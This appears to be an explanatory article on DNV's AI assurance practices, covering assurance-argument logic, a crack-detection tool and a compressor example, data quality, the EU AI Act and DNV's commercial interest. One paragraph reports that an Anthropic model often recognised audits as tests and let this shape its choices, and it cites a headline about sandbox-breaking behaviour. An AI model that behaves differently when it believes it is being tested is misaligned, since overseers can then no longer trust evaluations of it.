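A trial could test whether the defeater is true. One group of experts would physically inspect structures with known cracks, and a comparable group would examine photographs of the same structures. If the experts found 900 of 1,000 cracks by physical inspection and 895 in the photographs, the assessor could reject the defeater and rate the top claim as true. If they found only 700 in the photographs, the defeater would be true and the justification false, but the rule would still leave the top claim uncertain. Comparing the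 tool itself with physical inspection would be better, because the argument would then need no proxy. If the tool found 700 cracks and the experts found 900, the result would show that the top claim is false.

The developer could instead narrow the claim to "the tool finds cracks as well as an expert who examines the same photographs", which the evidence already supports. The structure's owner would then have to validate the new claim by deciding whether such a tool is useful. The owner should also ask about false alarms, which a hit rate doesn't measure. A tool that reported a crack in every photograph would have a perfect hit rate but would cause constant needless inspections.

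### Probabilities and alternative branches

Hafver and colleagues also give a probabilistic version of their rule:

P(C) = P(A)P(B) + 0.5(1 − P(B))

If the justification holds, C is as probable as A. If it fails, the formula gives C a probability of 0.5 to represent complete ignorance. With P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.8, P(C) = 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82.

They warn against using this version because the figure may suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. In this example, the 0.10 comes from the decision to represent ignorance as 0.5, not from any evidence, and even an argument with a worthless justification would score 0.5. If the formula gave C a probability of 0 whenever the justification failed, the result would be 0.72, the same as in Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which multiplies the two confidences. If it gave C a probability of 1, the result would be 0.92.

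Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless defend careful use of numbers, since words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, they note, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major strategic failure. They also give an example of numbers misleading people. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the shuttle's seals. Bloomfield and Rushby's method calculates confidence only after an argument has passed a logical check and a search for defeaters.

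Hafver and colleagues accept that probabilities could show which uncertainties most affect the conclusion, which their three values cannot do. They respond that nobody should accept an argument that still contains uncertainties, so the team should keep refining it. But a team with a limited budget has to choose which uncertainty to investigate first, and even a rough numerical ranking could help, provided nobody uses it to approve the system.

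Hafver and colleagues also state that any uncertain claim or defeater makes the top claim uncertain. This is correct if every step in the argument needs all its branches and no claim is false, but it is too strong for an argument with an "or" step. Suppose a ferry needs at least one working way to stop, either its thrusters or its anchor. If the claim about the thrusters is true and the claim about the anchor is uncertain, the combined claim is true in standard three-valued logic, because nothing learned about the anchor could change it. Similarly, an "and" step with one false branch is false even if another branch is uncertain.

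An assessor should still be cautious about treating two pieces of evidence as alternatives. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss software that engineers have both tested and checked by static analysis, which examines code without running it. Each method removes different concerns, so they accept the conclusion only if both sub-arguments are sound. If testing leaves 5% doubt, static analysis leaves 10%, and the two are independent, they calculate a combined doubt of 0.5%. If an assessor is only 90% confident that the methods are diverse and independent enough, overall confidence drops from 99.5% to just under 90%.

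Hafver and colleagues had not tested their method on real cases when they published it. The crack-detection example illustrates the rules but cannot show whether different assessors would rate the same evidence the same way.

### When evidence expires

A true rating does not last indefinitely. If the developer retrains the crack detector, the old test results describe a model that is no longer in use. A new camera or a structure with flaking paint can make real inspection images differ from the test images. A new use, such as letting the tool decide that a structure needs no physical inspection, requires a new top claim, which the stakeholders have to validate. Structuring the argument helps the team see which parts to renew.

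DNV's 2023 launch statement warned that each data point could invalidate a certificate. That warning applies better to a system that keeps learning in service than to a crack detector with fixed parameters. A single photograph of a serious crack that the detector missed can still affect its assurance, because it changes the evidence about the detector even though the detector is the same. Detecting a gradual shift in the data usually takes many photographs.

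The same statement promised assurance that is continuous, or at least as frequent as changes to the system. If a developer retrains a model every three months, this could mean reviewing the affected claims each quarter. No human assessor could keep up with a system that changes within milliseconds. An argument for such a system would have to cover the limits on its learning, such as an automatic check that blocks any update that lowers its score on a fixed test.

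In its March 2026 position paper, DNV argues that suitable assurance methods already exist, but that companies need to match them with operational approaches such as MLOps (machine learning operations), the routines for training, releasing and monitoring models. In its announcement of the paper, DNV describes this continuous assurance as monitoring systems in real time, regularly updating the evidence, and reassessing risks and requirements.

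Monitoring fits well with the control test of Hafver and colleagues. If software can reliably identify unfamiliar photographs and pass them to a human expert, the team may be able to assume that the remaining images resemble the test set. But the software can only monitor what it can observe. It can detect a change in brightness immediately but cannot count the cracks the tool has missed, so experts would have to keep physically inspecting a sample of structures.

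Language models are a harder case. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on an Anthropic model. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), in 43% of automated audit transcripts this model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. Hafver and colleagues do not discuss such models, but under their interpretation criterion, good behaviour is ambiguous when the model treats the situation as a test. It can support a claim about real use only alongside evidence that the model behaves the same way when it does not treat the situation as a test.

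## Related DNV practices, the EU AI Act and reception

Much of the evidence about an AI-enabled system concerns its sensors, data and models, which DNV covers in separate recommended practices. For example, a company might want to use machine learning to predict when the bearings of a gas compressor on an offshore platform will fail. Markussen and colleagues describe a similar system for drilling equipment. Sensors record vibration, temperature and pressure, and the software learns from past failures and maintenance reports to warn of new failures. Errors matter most when the software also sets the maintenance intervals, because a missed fault can then leave the machine uninspected. The table shows which DNV practice covers each question about the compressor.

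| Practice | Subject | Question |
|---|---|---|
| DNV-RP-0317 | Sensor systems | Are the readings right, and do they arrive? |
| DNV-RP-0497 | Data quality | Do the stored records suit the purpose, and do they represent faults? |
| DNV-RP-0510 | Data-driven applications | Can the company rely on software that draws conclusions from these data? |
| DNV-RP-0665 | Machine learning | Does the trained model hold up on new data? |
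| DNV-RP-0513 | Simulation models | Does a simulated bearing fault resemble a real one? |
| DNV-RP-A204 | Digital twins | Does the computer model of the compressor still match the machine? |
| DNV-RP-A203 | Technology qualification | Does a new piece of equipment, such as a new type of sensor, work as intended? |
| DNV-RP-0671 | AI-enabled systems | Does the platform stay safe when people act on the predictions? |

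The practices cite one another, and mostly the more general ones cite the more specific. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, DNV-RP-0671 cites the practices on data-driven applications and machine learning. The machine-learning practice cites the one on data-driven applications and, also according to GlobalSpec, those on sensors, data quality and digital twins. The practice on data-driven applications cites the one on data quality.

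### Sensors and data quality

DNV's *Assurance of data collection and transmission in sensor systems* (2023) combines a technical assessment with an assessment of the organisation that designs, maintains or operates the equipment. The technical assessment covers the requirements for the equipment, the ways it can fail and the quality of the data it must deliver. DNV wants both because good equipment will not keep producing good data if nobody looks after it. On the compressor, the technical assessment might find that a vibration sensor repeats its last reading when its cable breaks, and the organisational assessment might find that nobody is responsible for detecting this.

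DNV's *Assurance of data quality management* (2023), the current edition of DNV-RP-0497, treats data as an asset that a company has to manage, much like a ship or a power grid. In 55 pages it sets out a way to measure whether data meet the criteria for a particular use, a way to measure how capable an organisation is of keeping them at that level, and a risk analysis for deciding which problems to fix first. A brochure for DNV's data services distinguishes three kinds of quality:

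- Syntactic quality is how well the data follow the specified format and rules. A temperature record with text in a number field fails this test.
- Semantic quality is how well the data match reality. When the sensor reports 72 °C, the bearing should be at 72 °C.
- Pragmatic quality is how well the data suit a purpose. Accurate hourly readings are of little use for predicting a fault that develops in ten minutes.

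Data can be flawless in the first two respects and still be useless for predicting failures. Markussen and colleagues observe that companies often have plenty of data on normal operation but little on the faults they want to predict. Suppose the compressor's records cover 10,000 days and its bearings failed on 12 of them. A program that reports "healthy" every day would be right 99.88% of the time but never predict a failure. Twelve failures are also too few to measure a model's detection rate precisely. If a model catches all 12 in a fair test, its true detection rate could still be as low as 78%, because a model with that rate would catch 12 in a row about one time in twenty.

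Successful maintenance can make the shortage worse. When the crew replaces a bearing after the model gives a warning, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. Markussen and colleagues warn of such feedback loops, in which a model's output affects the data it is later trained on. The company can reduce this problem by inspecting each bearing after removal and recording its condition.

DNV-RP-0497 does not explain how to check the data in each context. Oil IT Journal objected to this generality in *DNV GL’s Data Quality Assessment Framework*, its review of the 2017 edition, arguing that errors often lie deep inside the data, where only someone who knows the field can spot and fix them. The reviewer feared that high-level maturity scores could create a false sense of security.

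The compressor's maintenance log shows why this objection still matters. The log records the date on which the crew replaced each bearing, but the damage may have begun three weeks earlier. A model trained on those dates would then learn to treat those three weeks as healthy operation. The log could pass every format check, and the company could score well for its data management, even though a compressor engineer would see the problem at once. DNV can fairly answer that a general document has to leave such checks to specialists, but the assurance argument then has to include evidence that a specialist made them.

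Software can do some of the routine checking. In *Digital trust for physical and digital assets*, DNV's Karl John Pedersen (2024) presented a DNV tool that monitors sensor data with rules for outliers, noise and drift. A sensor drifts when its readings slowly move away from the true value. A slow rise in a bearing's measured temperature could therefore mean that the sensor is drifting or that the bearing is wearing out. Engineers can't tell which from one sensor alone, but they usually can by comparing its readings with those of a second sensor on the same bearing.

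### Machine-learning models

Two DNV practices apply to the compressor's model. DNV's *Taking AI and other digital technologies from hype to real value* describes DNV-RP-0510 as suitable for many data-driven applications, particularly those with "classical AI", and announces an update for early 2024. DNV-RP-0665, dated October 2023, is specific to machine learning. Its purpose, according to *Taking AI from hype to real value*, is to ensure that an application does what it is meant to do within acceptable risk.

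The outline of DNV's *AI training course* lists the main requirements of DNV-RP-0665. Some concern the organisation, including its maturity and how it manages data, risk and decisions. Others concern the project, such as planning and quality management, and the stages of the application's lifecycle. The rest concern seven features of the application itself: performance, robustness, transparency, security, privacy, fairness and human oversight. For the compressor, performance means whether the model predicts failures in time, and robustness includes what it does when a sensor drops out. Privacy may matter if the maintenance reports name technicians. Fairness matters far less for the compressor than it would for software that sorts job applications.

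Participants in the course also learn to determine a high-risk application's complexity level and which requirements apply to it. These levels help a team plan its work, but McGeorge and Glomsrud prefer to judge the evidence directly. A simple model can do a lot of harm if a crew relies on it to schedule gas compressor inspections, so a low complexity level should not by itself justify weak evidence.

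Models most often fail on new data because of overfitting, which means that they have learned accidental details of their training data. If all 12 failures happened in winter, the model might treat cold seawater as a sign of bearing damage. A test can hide this if the developers shuffle all the readings and set a tenth of them aside for testing. Readings taken a minute apart are almost identical, so the training data will contain near-copies of the test failures. *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), from the rival classification society Bureau Veritas, describes this as data leakage and warns that it makes performance look unrealistically high. The developers can get a fairer result by keeping all readings from some failures, or from some compressors, out of the training data and testing on those.

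A model that passes this test can still deteriorate as conditions change. After an overhaul, the compressor may run faster and vibrate more, so the model raises false alarms until the crew starts ignoring them. Markussen and colleagues recommend evaluating the model periodically and retraining it when necessary. They also suggest models that adapt continuously, but if a bearing wears out over several months, such a model could learn to classify each stage of the damage as normal.

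### Simulations, digital twins and technology qualification

Developers can make up for scarce fault data by simulating faults. They then also have to argue that the simulated faults resemble real ones, and the practice on simulation models applies to that claim. Markussen and colleagues note that well-designed synthetic data can help, but that repeated training on AI-generated data can make a model's results converge until they are useless.

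If the company keeps a digital twin of the compressor, it can also use DNV-RP-A204. DNV (2023) says the practice covers the quality of the twin, the maturity of the organisations that build and maintain it, and the risk of relying on its information. If nobody updated the twin after the overhaul, it would generate faults for the compressor as it was before.

DNV-RP-A203, on technology qualification, has the strongest regulatory position of the group. The guidelines to Norway's offshore regulations name it as a way to meet the requirement that companies qualify new technology. Markussen and colleagues nevertheless consider it insufficient for AI because it focuses on physical components, with limited guidance on software, and because AI may also require changes elsewhere in the system.

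AI also complicates the tests that qualification depends on. After changing a program, engineers normally rerun old tests to check that the results have not changed. Some AI systems give different results for identical input, so a different result does not prove that the change broke something. Engineers may have to repeat each test many times and compare the spread of results.

DNV-RP-0671 covers the effect on the whole platform. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may cite continuous data analysis as a reason to test equipment less often, which leaves dangerous faults hidden for longer. If a shutdown valve develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average and the crew tests it every year, a fault stays hidden for about six months, and the valve is out of action about 1% of the time. Testing every two years doubles that share to 2%. The longer interval is acceptable only if the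 software detects enough of these faults to compensate, or if the platform can tolerate a less reliable valve, and a high score on bearing failures is not evidence of either.

### Conformity with the EU AI Act

In its launch statement of October 2023, DNV described its new practices as "a practical interpretation of the EU AI Act", the European Union's law on AI. According to Operations Engineer, DNV-RP-0671 provides no legal advice to ensure compliance. The two statements are compatible if "interpretation" only means help with organising evidence. DNV could not have interpreted the Act's final text, because it published the practice in September 2023 and the EU did not adopt the Act until June 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the legislators changed the original proposal in several ways and added a chapter on general-purpose AI models.

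The Act sets its strictest requirements short of a ban for "high-risk" systems, and deciding whether a system is one of them takes legal judgement. Markussen and colleagues explain that a system can be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in the supply of gas. They understand this to cover AI whose failure could interrupt gas deliveries, even if the petroleum industry would not call it a safety system. The compressor's model could therefore be high-risk although it only monitors bearings. But the Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. Markussen and colleagues consider it unclear whether advisory and condition-monitoring systems are high-risk.

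A system's risk class can also change with its use. If the company bought the model to plan its stock of spare parts and later lets it set the compressor's service schedule, the system may become high-risk and subject to all the requirements for that class. DNV-RP-0671 helps here because it makes the intended use explicit, and a new use needs a new claim.

The Act requires risk management, quality assurance, testing, data management and documentation for high-risk systems. Companies have to work out for themselves what this means in practice, which Markussen and colleagues describe as labour-intensive. A company could turn the data requirements into claims about the compressor's records and attach the evidence discussed above. It would still need a lawyer to confirm that the claims capture what the law requires.

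Authorities presume that a system built to a harmonised European standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the standards take legal effect when the Commission publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal. No DNV document can provide the same presumption, so a company that relies on DNV-RP-0671 has to show conformity with its own evidence.

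The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had until the end of April 2025 to finish the standards for high-risk AI. According to Bureau Veritas, seven were still in progress in July 2025, including those on risk management, datasets, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. A developer who wants to rely on one in late 2026 would need to check that it is listed in the Official Journal, because a European standard is not automatically a harmonised one. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2025) adopts an international standard without changes. It may be useful for the compressor's data, but adoption alone gives no presumption of conformity.

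The EU has meanwhile postponed the deadlines. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June 2026. Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) explains that the new date for the uses listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. High-risk AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law has until August 2028.

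The reform did not change the requirements for risk management, data governance and human oversight in the Annex III categories. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises it as mostly cosmetic and argues that it only gives the EU more time. It also gives the compressor's owner more time to collect examples of the failures the model has to predict.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the organisation

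The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisations behind AI systems, which DNV-RP-0671 leaves out. The ISO standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its work with AI. An independent body can certify an organisation against it. An auditor would examine, for instance, whether the company has a procedure for approving a retrained model, whereas an assurance case under DNV-RP-0671 would address whether the model still predicts bearing failures.

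The AI Act requires companies with high-risk systems to provide evidence of both kinds. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 may not satisfy even the organisational part, since CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate standard on quality management for regulatory purposes. DNV's practices on sensors, data quality, machine learning and digital twins also include assessments of organisations. Using them with DNV-RP-0671 therefore gives a company some of the missing organisational evidence, but only on those subjects.

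### Reception

DNV advertises that DNV-RP-0671 is in the British government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, but the government states that inclusion is not an endorsement. The listing makes the practice easier to find but is not evidence that it works.

DNV's own staff wrote the report for the Norwegian offshore regulator, so it is weaker support than an independent report would be. Markussen and colleagues give DNV-RP-0671 one line in their list of guidelines, as a practice for assessing AI systems. They describe AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety assurance into the development of machine-learning components, in somewhat more detail. The two are compatible, since a team could use AMLAS to produce evidence about the compressor's model and DNV-RP-0671 to argue about the platform. Markussen and colleagues proposed a joint petroleum guideline more than a year after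 DNV published its practice, which suggests that even these DNV staff did not see a general document as a substitute for one that the industry had agreed on.

Citations of DNV-RP-0671 by people outside DNV are hard to find. McGeorge and Glomsrud, who work for DNV, cite it and present their 2025 method as a way to extend it and make it easier to apply.

Bureau Veritas's guidelines of October 2025 include a long appendix of laws and standards, among them ISO/IEC 42001, but name no DNV practice. Bureau Veritas is a competitor with little reason to advertise DNV's work, so the omission is not evidence about the quality of that work. It does show that a supplier can face quite different expectations from two classification societies. Bureau Veritas lists 18 items of documentation for an assessment. The deployer (the company that operates the system) sets the limits within which the system counts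 as reliable, but Bureau Veritas reserves the right to reject them. It gives a maximum error rate of 0.3 as an example of a limit it might find too lax. A supplier can plan for a list of documents more easily than for an open-ended argument, although a complete set of documents can still fail to address the most important risk.

There appears to be no published assessment of a named commercial product against DNV-RP-0671, and no independent evaluation of the practice. The Trondheim ferry followed a separate DNV framework. DNV names the shipping company Frontline as a customer for a data maturity assessment, but that assessment concerned the company's data management. Customers may have used the practice confidentially, as companies rarely publish their assurance cases. Without published cases, outsiders cannot judge how much work the practice takes or whether it finds problems that other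 methods miss.

### DNV's commercial interest

DNV writes these practices and also earns money from them. It sells a two-day course on DNV-RP-0665 and offers data maturity assessments based on DNV-RP-0497. Its monitoring tool can supply certificates as well as quality indicators. A company in this position gains from requirements that call for more assurance, and from wording so general that customers need help with it. Oil IT Journal described the 2017 data quality document as a new introduction to DNV's consulting services. DNV's own researchers hold that when a source has a conflict of interest, a trusted party without one needs to verify its evidence, and it is reasonable to apply the same rule to DNV.

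DNV planned to invite outside comments before it published DNV-RP-0671, which would give critics a chance to get self-serving requirements removed. But DNV does not appear to have published the comments or its answers, so outsiders cannot tell what the comments changed.

A better reply is that anyone can use the practice. The text is free to people who register. DNV has an advantage because it knows the document best, but a company can apply the practice with its own staff or hire one of DNV's competitors.

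DNV can also reply that an explicit argument can be inspected. If the case for the compressor's model is based on 12 failures, a critic can see this and object, regardless of who wrote the case or what they earned from it. This is the most convincing of the three replies, but it protects only people who are allowed to read the case. A buyer can use the contract to require access to the evidence and, where DNV helped build the case, a review by a different firm.
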